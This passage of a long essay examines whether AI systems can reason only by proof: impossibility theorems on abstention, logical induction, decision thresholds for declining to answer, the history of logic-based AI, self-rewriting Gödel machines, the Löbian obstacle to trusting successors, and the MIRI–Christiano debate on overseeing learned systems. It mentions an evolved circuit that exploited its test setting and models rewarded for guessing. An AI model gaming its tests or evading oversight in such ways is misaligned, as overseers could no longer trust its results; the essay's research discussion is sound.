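If every description is permitted, no program can always answer and always be right. Anyone with the system's code can defeat it by writing a program for the second rate that runs the system on this very problem, one step at a time. Until the system answers, the program returns 1/2. Once the system answers, the program shifts the rate by an amount too small to contradict the values it has already returned. It shifts the rate up if the system gave at least half the time to the first treatment, and down otherwise, so the answer is wrong. If the system never answers, the rate is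 exactly 1/2 and the system has failed on an easy question. Extra computing time does not help, because the program keeps returning 1/2 until the system answers. Bastounis and colleagues show that every system that always answers fails on infinitely many such descriptions, and that in MATLAB the shortest need be only about 3,300 characters longer than the system's own program.

A second program that checks the answers cannot fix this. Suppose the checker is given that two seconds of the first treatment is a right answer, and must determine whether two seconds of the second is right too. The second answer is right only if the rates are exactly equal, and no finite number of approximations can establish that.

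A checker that tosses coins does no better. If it had a better than even chance of being right on every input, someone could turn it into a checker that is always right by running through the possible sequences of coin tosses until more than half of them had led to the same verdict. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that an AI system cannot be "almost sure", because it is either certain or no better than a coin toss. But the theorem concerns the chance of being right on each input, including the traps, so it does not rule out a checker that is right on 95 per cent of the questions people actually ask.

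Sometimes a system can give a right answer that no system can justify. For example, in a variant of the trap, the program for the second rate searches for a proof, from some fixed set of axioms, that a particular answer is right, instead of running an AI system. If it finds a proof, it shifts the rate so that the answer is wrong. Axioms that prove only true statements cannot yield such a proof, so the search never succeeds, the rate stays at 1/2 and every split is right. But those axioms do not prove that any of the splits is right. Bastounis and colleagues compare this part of their result to Gödel's theorem.

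#### Giving up after M minutes

The last part of the theorem describes a way out by allowing the answer "I don't know". A system with a limit of M minutes computes the second rate more and more precisely. If the approximation becomes precise enough to rule out 1/2 in time, the system gives the answer and a proof; otherwise it abstains. For a rate of 0.5001, an approximation within 2⁻¹⁵ of the true value is always enough. The system is never wrong, and for every problem except the tie, there is a time limit long enough for it to answer. At the tie, it abstains however long it has.

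No program can recognise the hopeless cases in advance and so replace the time limit. Bastounis and colleagues show this with an "I don't know" function, which is 1 for descriptions the system will answer if it runs for long enough and 0 for those it never will. Running the system for longer may reveal a 1, but it can never confirm a 0. A system that is never wrong therefore has to find out what it cannot answer by trying and giving up. This partly vindicates the time limit that Levesque and Brachman called a pseudo-solution for their robot, because here, at least, we can state which questions the system will eventually answer, and nothing better than a time limit is available.

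Anders Hansen (2026), who co-wrote the paper and whose team also found the mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, has since made a broader claim. In a talk listed as the Isaac Newton Institute's *Necessary mechanisms for super AI and stopping hallucinations*, he described an "indeterminacy function", which determines when a system is correct and when it cannot answer with complete confidence. He claimed that no machine will surpass human intelligence without computing one, and that no current chatbot does. His reason is that a system more than 50 per cent sure could rewrite itself to become certain. This resembles the argument about coin tosses and has the same limitation if "more than 50 per cent" has to hold for every input.

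#### How much the traps matter

In the treatment example, falling into a trap does almost no harm. Suppose a system computes the second rate to within a millionth and then picks whichever treatment looks faster. It picks the wrong one only if the rates differ by less than a millionth, in which case the patient's treatment lasts at most about four millionths of a second longer than necessary. A system that promised a plan within a hundredth of a second of the shortest could always answer and always be right, apart from an equally tiny error in the dose. The paradox in this example comes from demanding the best plan itself when one almost as good would do. (As van Rooij and colleagues found, a lower standard does not make every problem easier.)

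It is also unclear how far the theorem applies to language models. Bastounis and colleagues gave treatment problems to ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced, and both made mistakes, but models of that time made arithmetic mistakes for many reasons. The guaranteed trap for a system is longer than the part of its program that does arithmetic. If that part is a whole neural network, the trap could run to hundreds of gigabytes, although the system may also fail on shorter problems. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, uses the theorem to argue for more abstention but declines to apply it directly to language models, because nobody has shown that they reason consistently in the required sense. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Two mathematical perspectives on AI hallucinations*, questions whether the result extends beyond mathematical problems.

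### A program about its own checker

Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, reached a similar conclusion by a shorter route. Their theorem, presented at the Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC), concerns three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain.
- It is trusted by a group of people if they all assume that it is accurate, whether because of proofs, tests or both.
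- It has human-level reasoning if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to some instance of a task, the system has at least some chance of solving that instance too.

No system can have all three. We can show this with a checker A that reads a program and outputs "well-behaved", meaning that the program always stops, "not well-behaved", meaning that it doesn't, or "don't know". We assume for simplicity that A always finishes and involves no chance. A program G, modeled on Turing's D, runs A on G's own text, loops forever if A outputs "well-behaved", and otherwise stops at once.

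If A is accurate, it cannot output "well-behaved", because G would then loop forever and the claim would be false. It cannot output "not well-behaved" either, because G would then stop. So A has to abstain, and G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this short argument and conclude that G is well-behaved, but A can never output that conclusion.

The users' proof depends on the premise that A is accurate. If their trust rests on tests, this premise is a guess. If nobody trusted A, nobody could prove in this way that G stops, and A's abstention would no longer count against it. A itself cannot safely use the premise. If it concluded from its own accuracy that G stops, and output that answer, G would loop. The users can safely draw the conclusion only because G runs A, not them. A different checker could also settle the question. Engineers could train a new version of A to recognise G, but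 Panigrahy and Sharan point out that the new version would have a G of its own. They avoid claiming that people surpass every machine, a conclusion that the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose drew from Gödel's theorem.

The argument also applies to questions that matter more for safety, such as whether a program is harmful. If a harmful action replaces the endless loop, the argument covers any checker meant to recognise harmful programs, provided the checker itself always finishes and does no harm. It still holds when everything is finite. Suppose a program runs A to predict whether the program will stop within T steps, and stops only if A outputs that it will not. If A output this early, the program would stop well before T steps, and A would be wrong. So an accurate A must either run for nearly T steps or abstain. If T is 10¹⁵, a computer that takes a billion steps per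 second needs more than 11 days, while a person who trusts A can see the answer within minutes.

Letting the checker express uncertainty does not remove the problem. Panigrahy and Sharan considered programs that toss coins, and required only that the checker output "halts" with a probability within 0.25 of the true probability that the program halts. For any checker that always finishes and meets this requirement, some program provably halts with probability at least 0.99, yet the checker always abstains on it.

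Panigrahy and Sharan say that their definitions are strict, and that looser versions of all three properties might be achievable together and still useful in practice. Their definition of human-level reasoning is especially demanding, because a system fails it by leaving a single instance unsolved. A capable system, as the argument uses the term, only has to match skilled people over a range of tasks, so failing to judge one odd program about the system itself would hardly matter.

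A guesser would not do better on these questions, because both verdicts that A could give on G are false and every answer to a treatment trap is wrong. These theorems show that a system that is never wrong must sometimes abstain, but they do not show that it must abstain often.

### Certainty and scope

Abstentions or errors might still become common as a system takes on a wider range of tasks. The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, tried to express this suspicion as an inequality:

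C(M) × S(M) ≤ k

Here M is an AI system and C(M) is its certainty, defined as 1 minus its probability of error on its worst input. A system that is wrong one time in a hundred on that input has a certainty of 0.99. S(M) is the system's scope, K(I) + K(O), where I is the set of possible inputs and O is the set of possible outputs. K measures complexity in bits by the length of the shortest program, as Legg did. The constant k lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every sufficiently expressive system. If the inequality held, a system with perfect certainty could have a scope of at most k, and any system with a larger scope would sometimes have to err. Floridi did not claim to have proved the inequality. He welcomed attempts to prove or disprove it and suspected that it would survive as an empirical regularity.

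*No Universal Hyperbola* (Immediato, 2025) disproved the inequality as published. In one of the two standard versions of K, every description takes at least one bit, so every system has a scope of at least 2. Any system with a certainty of one half or more then breaks the inequality, because the product of its certainty and scope is at least 1 and k is less than 1.

For the other version, Immediato used a system that matches its specification on a finite set of inputs. Suppose a courier firm has 1,000 customer numbers, drawn at random from a million, and a list assigning each customer to a depot. The system looks up the number and outputs the depot. The list is the specification, so the system is never wrong and its certainty is 1. Because the numbers follow no pattern, describing which ones are in use takes about 11,000 bits. The product is therefore at least about 11,000, but the inequality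 requires it to be below 1. A longer list would make the product larger.

The example also shows a problem with the measure of scope. The set of all texts of up to a million characters is enormous, but a very short program can describe it, so it adds less to a system's measured scope than the courier's list does. Floridi gave GPT-4 as an example of a system with a large scope, but K measures how irregular a set is, not how broad it is. In an earlier critique, *Epistemic Trade-Off*, Immediato (2025) called the underlying intuition compelling but objected that no algorithm can compute K in general, so engineers and regulators could not use the inequality to assess a real system.

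The intuition is partly right, because as a system's range widens, it usually gets harder to specify the right answers and to establish them in time. The courier's system is certain only because somebody has already written down every right answer. A similar table for all questions of exactly 100 characters, using 26 letters and a space, would need about 10¹⁴³ entries. Nobody could build it, and nobody knows what many of the entries should be. For some tasks, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a blocked road, nobody has precisely stated what makes an output right. This difficulty is practical, and no theorem yet gives a formula for it. It also doesn't rule out a broad system that is never wrong because it often abstains.

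### Betting on a distant digit of pi

The clearest account of what a reasoner gains by holding unproved beliefs is *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The paper describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them.

The definition of pi determines whether the digit at position 10^(10^10) is a 7, but no computer will get that far, since the position number alone has more than ten billion digits. A purely deductive system would abstain. Most people would put the chance at one in ten and use that figure to make decisions. They would refuse a £1 ticket that pays £5 if the digit is a 7, because it is worth about 50 pence, but they would buy one that pays £20, because it is worth about £2. A system that only abstains has no reason to treat the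 two tickets differently.

Garrabrant and colleagues imagined a market in which every mathematical claim has a share worth £1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets the prices, and a price of 10 pence means it gives the claim a 10 per cent probability. Each day a theorem prover adds to the list of proved statements, the reasoner announces its prices, and traders buy or sell. A trader is any program that chooses its trades for day n in time polynomial in n. A trader exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A reasoner whose prices no trader can exploit is called a logical inductor.

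This condition has many consequences. For example, suppose that on day 1 the market prices the claim that the 10th digit of pi is a 7, on day 2 the same claim about digit 10^10, on day 3 about digit 10^(10^10), and so on. Suppose about one in ten of these digits is a 7 and no trader can predict which. If the price stayed at 5 pence, a trader that kept buying would gain 5 pence per share on average, and its profits would grow without limit. If the price stayed at 15 pence, a trader could do the same by selling. So the price must approach 10 pence. Nobody has proved that all ten digits are equally common in pi, so the 10 per cent figure is a good guess.

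#### Getting ahead of the proofs

A logical inductor can also assign high probabilities to true claims long before their proofs arrive. Suppose a fast program can list a sequence of provable claims, one per day, but the proofs are so long that the theorem prover takes vastly longer to reach each new one. A trader with £1 could wait until the claim of the day costs less than 90 pence, buy a share, hold it until the proof appears, and then repeat. Each purchase would earn more than 10 pence, so if prices below 90 pence kept appearing for ever, the trader's profits would have no limit. So from some day on, every new claim must cost at least 90 pence on the day it appears. The same reasoning works for any price below £1.

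Logical induction outpaces deduction by assigning probabilities to claims before they are proved. Both the inductor and a purely deductive system can use the same theorem prover, but the deductive system has to wait for each proof. When claims of one kind keep turning out true, the inductor assigns a higher probability to the next one, though it could be wrong about any of them.

The inductor can handle a claim about its own prices, such as "the price of this claim today is below 50 pence". If the price were clearly lower, the claim would be true and traders would buy, and if it were clearly higher, the claim would be false and they would sell. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price gets ever closer to 50 pence. This is consistent with Panigrahy and Sharan's result on probabilities, which concerns a system whose probabilities must be nearly right for every program. The inductor's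 guarantee applies to the long run, so any price may be badly wrong on a given day.

#### What it costs to compute

Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets their condition. Each day it adds one more trader from a list of all possible traders, limits how much each may lose, and pools them into a single large trader. It then searches for prices at which the pooled trader can gain almost nothing that day, whichever claims turn out to be true. Such prices always exist, roughly because raising the price of anything the trader buys and lowering the price of anything it sells eventually leaves it with no good trades.

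The algorithm searches by brute force. With only 50 claims and prices in whole pence, there are about 10¹⁰⁰ possible price lists, and the algorithm needs much finer prices than that. Even so, the positions in the pi example grow so fast that the algorithm would eventually set its prices long before anyone could calculate the digits. But for mathematical questions of ordinary difficulty, working out the answer would be far quicker than running the algorithm. The theorems also give no date by which the prices must be good.

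Logical induction therefore offers no practical way to build a capable system. It does show that a precisely defined procedure can, in principle, form good beliefs about claims before they are proved, and that people can prove this about the procedure as a whole. A ban on unproved answers would still forbid anyone to act on the 10 per cent estimate, because the proof covers the long-run behaviour of the prices and not the estimate for this digit.

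### How often a system can decline to answer

Whether a system should answer depends on how likely it is to be right and on what each outcome is worth. Let p be the probability that its answer is right, G the gain from a right answer, L the loss from a wrong one and A the cost of abstaining. Answering is better on average if

pG − (1 − p)L > −A

which is the same as p > (L − A) / (G + L).

If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, and abstaining does neither, the system should answer whenever it is more than 50 per cent sure. If an error does 99 times as much harm, the system should be more than 99 per cent sure. But if abstaining also does 50 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold falls to 49 per cent. A system that has to act in an emergency may therefore be right to choose an option that will probably fail.

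A ban on unproved answers sets the threshold at certainty. If abstaining causes no loss, the formula gives that threshold only when the loss from an error is unlimited. Somebody who fears human extinction may think this assumption close enough to true for decisions such as whether to release a system that nobody could later switch off. It makes no sense for delivery rounds, where a wrong answer adds a few kilometres. The ban is also harder to justify under the formula when abstaining could itself lead to disaster, because A, the loss from abstaining, is then large too.

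Current language models have often had the opposite incentive. Ravikumar found that none of four widely used tests gives credit for abstaining. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a random guess earns a quarter of a mark on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. With no penalty for errors, the threshold in the formula is zero, so a model should always answer. Ravikumar reports an experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues across 20 datasets, in which models trained for reasoning were on average 24 per cent worse at abstaining when they should, though the experiment compared only two pairs of models. On another test from 2025, which deducted as much for a wrong answer as it gave for a right one, only three of 36 models scored above zero. These models would probably benefit from abstaining more, but it doesn't follow that they would still be useful if they abstained whenever they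 lacked a proof.

Abstentions add up over a long task. If a job has 20 steps and the system has an independent one-in-ten chance of abstaining at each, it will finish the job without help only about 12 per cent of the time. If a person settles each open step, there will be two interruptions per job on average, so a dispatcher who oversees 100 jobs a day will have about 200 questions to answer. This may be acceptable for a system that assists skilled people, but it is hard to reconcile with one that is supposed to match them in limited time.

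The dispatcher won't be able to prove the answers to many of those questions, such as whether the bridge is open, either, so she will have to guess. When the machine abstains, the delivery still depends on a guess, but a person makes it. That may be worthwhile if people guess better or can be held responsible.

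## Attempts to build general intelligence on logic and proof

Theorems don't establish how often a machine that reasons only by deduction would have to abstain in everyday life, but attempts to build such machines provide some evidence. Most of the people who tried wanted general intelligence and thought logic was the way to get it. A smaller, later group studied proof because they wanted machines that people could trust.

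### Searching for proofs

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon developed the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956. It proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logical axioms. The simplest way to find a proof is to start from the axioms and apply every rule in every possible way until the theorem appears. Newell, Shaw and Simon called this the British Museum algorithm, after the monkeys at typewriters who would eventually reproduce every book in the museum. This soon takes too long as proofs get longer. With ten possible steps at each point, a computer that tried a thousand sequences per second would need over 30,000 years to try every sequence of 15 steps.

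The Logic Theorist worked backwards and used rules of thumb. To prove a statement q, it looked for a theorem it already had of the form "if p then q", and then tried to prove p. It skipped theorems that differed too much from its target in crude features such as the number of different variables, so it could miss one it needed. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*.

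The Logic Theorist guessed only while searching for proofs, so it would have satisfied a ban on unproved answers. These theorems did not require guessing either. Exhaustive search was hopeless, but it was about the worst exact method available. In 1960 the logician Hao Wang reported that his program, which used a better one, had proved more than 200 theorems from the same book in under three minutes of computing time.

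In 1958 John McCarthy proposed the Advice Taker, a program that would use logic to reason about everyday problems. It would store facts as sentences of logic and act once it had deduced that an action would achieve its goal. People could improve it by giving it new statements instead of rewriting it. In McCarthy's example, a man sits at his desk at home and wants to be at the airport. The program is given the facts that his car is at home, that he can walk anywhere at home and drive anywhere in the county, and that the airport is in the county. It deduces that he should walk to the car and drive to the airport.

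The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that this conclusion did not follow. A taxi might be cheaper, or the man might do better to cancel his flight. McCarthy's premises left out such considerations, and it was not obvious where a fuller list could stop. McCarthy never completed the program.

Logic programs became much more powerful in 1965, when Alan Robinson published the resolution rule in a form that covers statements about "all" and "some". Four years later, Cordell Green used it to plan a robot's actions. His program tried to prove that some sequence of actions would reach the goal, and any proof it found contained the plan. This worked on small problems, but a store of 1,000 clauses has about 500,000 pairs that the prover might try to combine, most of them irrelevant to the task. Green's colleagues at the Stanford Research Institute soon built a planner called STRIPS, which still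 described the world in logic but chose actions by a heuristic, preferring those that reduced the difference between the current situation and the goal.

James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, reviewed the whole field for Britain's Science Research Council in a report published in 1973. He blamed many of its disappointments on a combinatorial explosion. As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine the items grows much faster, so methods that work in a toy world fail in a realistic one. He applied this criticism to heuristic programs as well as logic-based ones, and thought heuristic programs did well only where people had built in detailed knowledge of the subject. British support for AI research shrank afterwards. McCarthy replied that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning.

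### Facts that stay the same

Bar-Hillel's objection concerned the premises, so faster search would not have answered it. In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty that they called the frame problem. Suppose a dispatcher's program knows that a van is red and stands at the depot, and that driving a van to an address puts it there. A person would assume that the van is still red after the drive, but this does not follow from the premises. Someone can add an axiom that driving leaves a van's colour unchanged, but the program will need more axioms for its number plate, the price of fuel, and so on. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 kinds of fact, there are 100,000 pairs, most of which need an axiom.

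In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed that, for a wide class of cases, about one axiom per kind of fact is enough. Each axiom lists everything that can change the fact, and the fact stays the same unless something on the list happens. This keeps the number of axioms manageable, but only because the programmer replaces the missing ones with a guess that each list is complete. If a fire can also change a van's colour and nobody thought of fires, the program will prove something false.

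Preconditions cause the same trouble. Turning the key starts the car unless the battery is flat, the tank is empty or, in McCarthy's example, somebody has put a potato in the exhaust pipe. A program that had to rule out every such possibility before relying on the car would never use it.

People deal with this by assuming that things are normal until they learn otherwise. Ordinary logic cannot do so, because new premises never remove an old conclusion. If "all birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" imply that Tweety flies, they still imply it after "Tweety is a penguin" is added. In 1980 several researchers published nonmonotonic logics, which drop this property. Reiter's version has rules such as "if x is a bird, and nothing known contradicts the claim that x flies, conclude that x flies". A system with this rule concludes that Tweety flies, then withdraws the conclusion if it is given the facts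 that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins don't fly. The system is still guessing when it accepts that Tweety flies, though it follows a rule that anyone can read.

Such rules were hard to get right. In a 1986 example by Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at Fred. By default, a loaded gun stays loaded and a living person stays alive, but someone shot with a loaded gun dies. People conclude that Fred dies, which breaks one default. The leading logics of the time also allowed a second story, in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. That story breaks only one default too, so the rules gave no reason to prefer the first. Researchers later devised logics that handle this example correctly, but it was unclear which other examples each new logic would get wrong.

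Nonmonotonic logic lets a system use defaults to reach conclusions when facts are missing, but this does not save computing time and can increase it. Before applying a default, the system must check that nothing it knows contradicts the conclusion. If its knowledge consists of yes-or-no statements, this check is a satisfiability problem. In full first-order logic, no procedure can carry out the check in every case.

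### McDermott changes his mind

McDermott abandoned the logical approach in his 1987 essay *A Critique of Pure Reason*, which carried more weight because he had helped to invent nonmonotonic logic. He and others had planned to write down in logic what people know about the everyday world, and to work out later how a program would use it. He had come to think the plan depended on a false, unstated assumption that much of human reasoning is deduction or close to it.

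A mechanic who hears a grinding noise and concludes that the brake pads are worn is choosing the explanation that seems best. She can't deduce it, because other faults make the same noise. Planners do something similar when they adopt a plan that they know could fail and repair it along the way. Nonmonotonic logic was supposed to provide a general theory of such inferences, but after the Yale shooting problem, McDermott doubted that it could. He saw little choice but to write programs that make these inferences without a general justification for them.

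The journal printed replies from many of his colleagues, including Hayes's *A Critique of Pure Treason*. A common defence was that beliefs stated in logic need not be reached by deduction. A program could arrive at "the brake pads are worn" by any sort of guess. Because the belief is a sentence of logic, people can still read it and know what would make it true, and the program can deduce what follows from it.

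This is a reasonable defence of logic as a notation. It does not justify a ban on guessing, because it relies on something other than deduction to supply many of the beliefs. It does support the more modest hope that a capable system could guess in ways people can inspect.

### Forty years of writing down common sense

Douglas Lenat thought that these systems mainly lacked knowledge. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down by hand the common sense that encyclopedias leave out because every reader has it, such as the fact that people who have died stay dead. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. He hoped Cyc would then know enough to learn the rest largely by reading. By 2017 it held about 24.5 million rules and facts, which had taken well over 1,000 person-years to enter, and people were still adding more.

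Over time, Cyc's builders moved further from pure deduction. They gave up trying to make all the facts consistent and divided them into contexts, so that vampires can exist in the context of *Dracula* but not in biology. Most of the rules hold only by default, and Cyc compares the arguments for and against a conclusion before accepting it. General theorem proving was too slow, so the engineers wrote more than 1,000 specialised reasoning modules, each quick at one kind of problem.

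Cyc found paying customers and can show the steps behind its answers, which helps when people need to check them. But it never became able to teach itself. The original estimate was wrong partly because there is no clear limit to what common sense includes, as Bar-Hillel had pointed out in discussing a trip to the airport.

### A program that rewrites itself only on proof

Lenat and McCarthy turned to logic because they wanted capable machines. Other researchers started from machines that improve themselves, and asked how such a machine could be sure that a change was an improvement. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

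The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, which can be mediocre, and a program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, the cost of each computation, whatever is known about its surroundings, and the score it should maximise. The proof searcher produces pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite of the machine's code and a proof. A rewrite can even replace the proof searcher. The machine carries out a rewrite only if the proof establishes that doing so now gives a higher expected score than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code as it is includes the option of continuing to search for a better rewrite, so the machine does not simply accept the first small improvement.

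Suppose a Gödel machine plans delivery rounds and somebody offers it a new routing rule. In trials on 10,000 past days, the new rule gave a shorter round on 9,900 of them. Most programmers would install it, but the Gödel machine can do so only if its axioms about future deliveries imply that the rule will raise the expected score, after accounting for the computation it uses. Somebody has to supply these axioms, which can involve probabilities, so the proof may concern an average. Axioms that assume more about the world let the machine prove more improvements, but they are also more likely to be wrong.

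Schmidhuber acknowledged that even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful, and that a realistic machine must also ignore those it cannot prove useful within its limits of time and memory. He did not think this should worry anyone, because humans cannot do much either when a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness. That seems wrong, because people often adopt improvements that have worked in trials, as the programmer does with the routing rule.

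In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding program that uses a language model to propose changes to its own code and keeps the variants that do well in tests. They dropped the requirement for proof in Schmidhuber's original design because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. Their program's success rate on a set of software repair tasks rose from 20 to 50 per cent, and the original design has not produced anything comparable. But the newer program lacks the guarantee that proof was meant to provide, that a change which helps on the tests does no harm elsewhere.

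### Trusting one's successor

A machine that keeps rewriting itself has to trust its later versions. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents (systems that choose actions to reach a goal) that approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. They found that an agent that requires proof has difficulty approving even a successor like itself. They called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

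*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows how such problems arise in a simple design. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a component that suggests alternatives. This component can guess freely and doesn't need to be trusted, because the agent follows a rule close to a small-scale ban on unproved answers: it takes a suggestion only if given a valid proof that the expected result is at least as good as that of the default.

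Suppose the suggestion is to switch to a slightly faster version of the agent, with the same design and the same rules of proof. The agent can read the new version's code and prove that the new version will always either take its default action or act on a proof that another action is at least as good. To finish the argument, the agent must also establish that whatever the new version proves is true. An engineer who trusts the rules of proof can assume this, but the agent cannot, because it uses the same rules itself.

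Löb's theorem explains why. If a logical system S can prove the statement "if S proves P, then P is true" for some claim P, then S can prove P itself. To see this, add the axiom "P is false" to S. The enlarged system can deduce that S does not prove P, since otherwise P would be true. It can then deduce that adding "P is false" to S causes no contradiction, so it has proved itself free of contradictions. Gödel showed that a system of this kind can do that only if it contains a contradiction. Adding "P is false" to S therefore leads to a contradiction, which means that S can prove P.

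An agent that trusted its own method of proof in every case could therefore prove anything, including that every action is at least as good as its default, so it would have no grounds for rejecting even the worst suggested action.

Fallenstein and Soares gave an example of this failure that needs no formal logic. An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. It reasons that if it waits, at the next moment it will either press the button or have found a sound argument that somebody will press it later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it waits. At the next moment it reasons the same way, and it never presses the button. An agent limited to the usual axioms of mathematics avoids this mistake. It cannot prove that its later reasoning will be sound, which blocks harmless rewrites but also keeps it from justifying the wait, so it presses the button at once.

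There are partial ways around Löb's theorem. One is a ladder of logical systems, each with an axiom that the system below proves only truths. An agent that starts on the seventh rung can approve a successor on the sixth, and so on, for at most seven rewrites. A better scheme uses an endless series of systems in which proofs in each system can rely on the next, but only for claims of a restricted form. The claim that, for every t, the AI does not destroy the world by time t can have this form if a computer could check it for each t. An agent can then justify any number of rewrites. Löb's theorem therefore rules out a simple kind of self-trust, but not proofs that a property which matters for safety will survive from one version to the next.

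Much of this may not apply to systems that do not reason by proof. People, for example, more or less trust their own future judgement without any paradox. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch some results of their own for such agents. If an agent decides in one calculation what it would do in every possible situation, and its reward depends only on what it does and not on how it thinks, then it never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because no version of the agent has to trust another. For an agent that decides situation by situation, their simplest proof in effect assumes that the agent believes its own decisions are good, an assumption they called "bold and unjustifiable". According to Fallenstein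 and Soares, an early system that replaced proofs with probabilities was still open to the button problem in almost the same form.

### Principled or messy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares worked, used logic because it was the best tool available for making precise claims about what a program will do. MIRI was not trying to build a theorem-proving AI. Soares (2016) wrote in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that practical advanced systems "will almost certainly not be logic-based".

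Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explained the purpose of this work with the example of chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the whole tree of possible continuations. No computer can complete that search, but the description makes clear what a chess heuristic should approximate, and without it nobody could say why a heuristic should work. Soares and Fallenstein thought general intelligence lacked such a description, and that systems which could endanger lives should have one before anyone develops heuristics for them. They were not reassured by tests alone. In one experiment, researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio and picked up signals from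 nearby computers.

Two of the anonymous reviewers Soares was answering doubted that the obstacle would matter. One expected future agents to reason heuristically and use logic only where it helped. The same reviewer also suggested giving an agent enough rungs on the ladder for any finite number of rewrites. Soares replied that heuristics which approximate something unworkable will probably not work well either, and that the ladder treats a symptom. He agreed that people would probably be unable to prove strong claims about the systems they built. He thought the disagreement was about how hard it would be to make very capable systems safe without a principled understanding of how they reason.

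Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, was more hopeful about doing without a theory of good reasoning. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, described the dispute as one between "principled" AI, which follows such a theory, and "messy" AI, which people find by training or brute-force search and do not fully understand.

According to Taylor, MIRI's researchers had learned from experience that confusing problems often have simple principles behind them. A neural network trained to predict which mathematical claims are true may do well, but its designers would still not understand how to reason about unproved claims. MIRI's own answer to that question was the theory of logical induction. Designers who understand the principles can explain why a system takes an action and why it will keep behaving well in new situations, while those who don't are trusting a search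 that selected for good results on the cases it tested.

Christiano reasoned that safety researchers, as a small part of the field, were unlikely to invent a technology that beat everybody else's, and that a safe system much weaker than the unsafe ones would not protect anyone for long. He therefore wanted a way to turn whatever methods worked best, at that time mainly machine learning, into equally capable systems that do what people want. He also thought that good reasoning might be as messy as biology. Researchers had often tried to work out the principles of some human ability and program them in, but systems that learned their own rules had usually done better. If the conversion turned out to be impossible, a clear explanation of why would help persuade developers that they need to coordinate.

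Taylor (2017), in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, found gaps in ALBA, Christiano's scheme at the time for having people oversee a learning system with the help of other AI systems. She argued that it covers only abilities a system learns where feedback is available, not those that come from search or logic. Nobody can give a system quick, reliable feedback on philosophy, for example. Parts of the scheme were also hard to analyze formally because they depended on how well people reason with limited time, which nobody could model well. Each part might plausibly work, but she thought plausibility was a poor guide to what to do next.

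In his reply, Christiano granted that learning is not everything, but he considered it the dominant part of powerful AI, the most urgent part to make safe, and the hard part of analysing most alternatives. He hoped to use plausible empirical assumptions, backed by very good evidence, to argue that his approach was safe, but he did not expect a formal proof. He pointed out that people sensibly use toasters without a theory of how engineers think, provided they have watched the engineers work and tested the toasters. Another participant answered that some objects are too complex for this, such as a microprocessor that may contain a hidden backdoor.

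Evidence since then has supported Christiano's view of what powerful AI would be made of, though MIRI largely shared that view. It has not settled whether people can make such systems safe without understanding them. Christiano later looked for explicit explanations of what trained networks do, which he called heuristic arguments. This suggests that he too was not satisfied with testing alone.

MIRI's programme produced logical induction and a clearer account of the problems of self-trust, but no design for a safe and capable system. From 2017 the institute put much of its effort into new research directions that it mostly kept private, and at the end of 2020 it reported that these had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it considered alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time. Some of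 the theoretical work continues elsewhere. Demski and colleagues write that theorems about self-trust are still far from yielding significant practical advice.

### How much the failures prove

Nobody has built a capable system on deduction alone, although some very able people have tried to get much of the way there over nearly 70 years. This is evidence that it is hard, but slow computers, little money and missing knowledge also held the attempts back, and any of these could have stopped a workable idea.

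Slow computers are least convincing as an explanation for failure when the method was exhaustive search. If there are ten choices at each step, a computer a billion times faster can search only nine steps deeper in the same time. Better exact methods gain far more, as Wang's program did on the theorems from *Principia*. Hardware may explain why a good prover was too slow in 1970, but not the frame problem, which is about what to put in the premises.

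The effect of funding is harder to judge, because disappointing results reduce funding, and the lack of funding then causes more of them. In the 1970s, neural networks also had a record of large promises and small results, and few people paid for research on them, but it would have been badly wrong to conclude that they could never work. This comparison only partly favours logic, though. Researchers in both traditions could use the faster computers of the following decades, but learning systems turned extra computing power and data into broader abilities without anyone writing down more facts, while Cyc still needed people to enter them.

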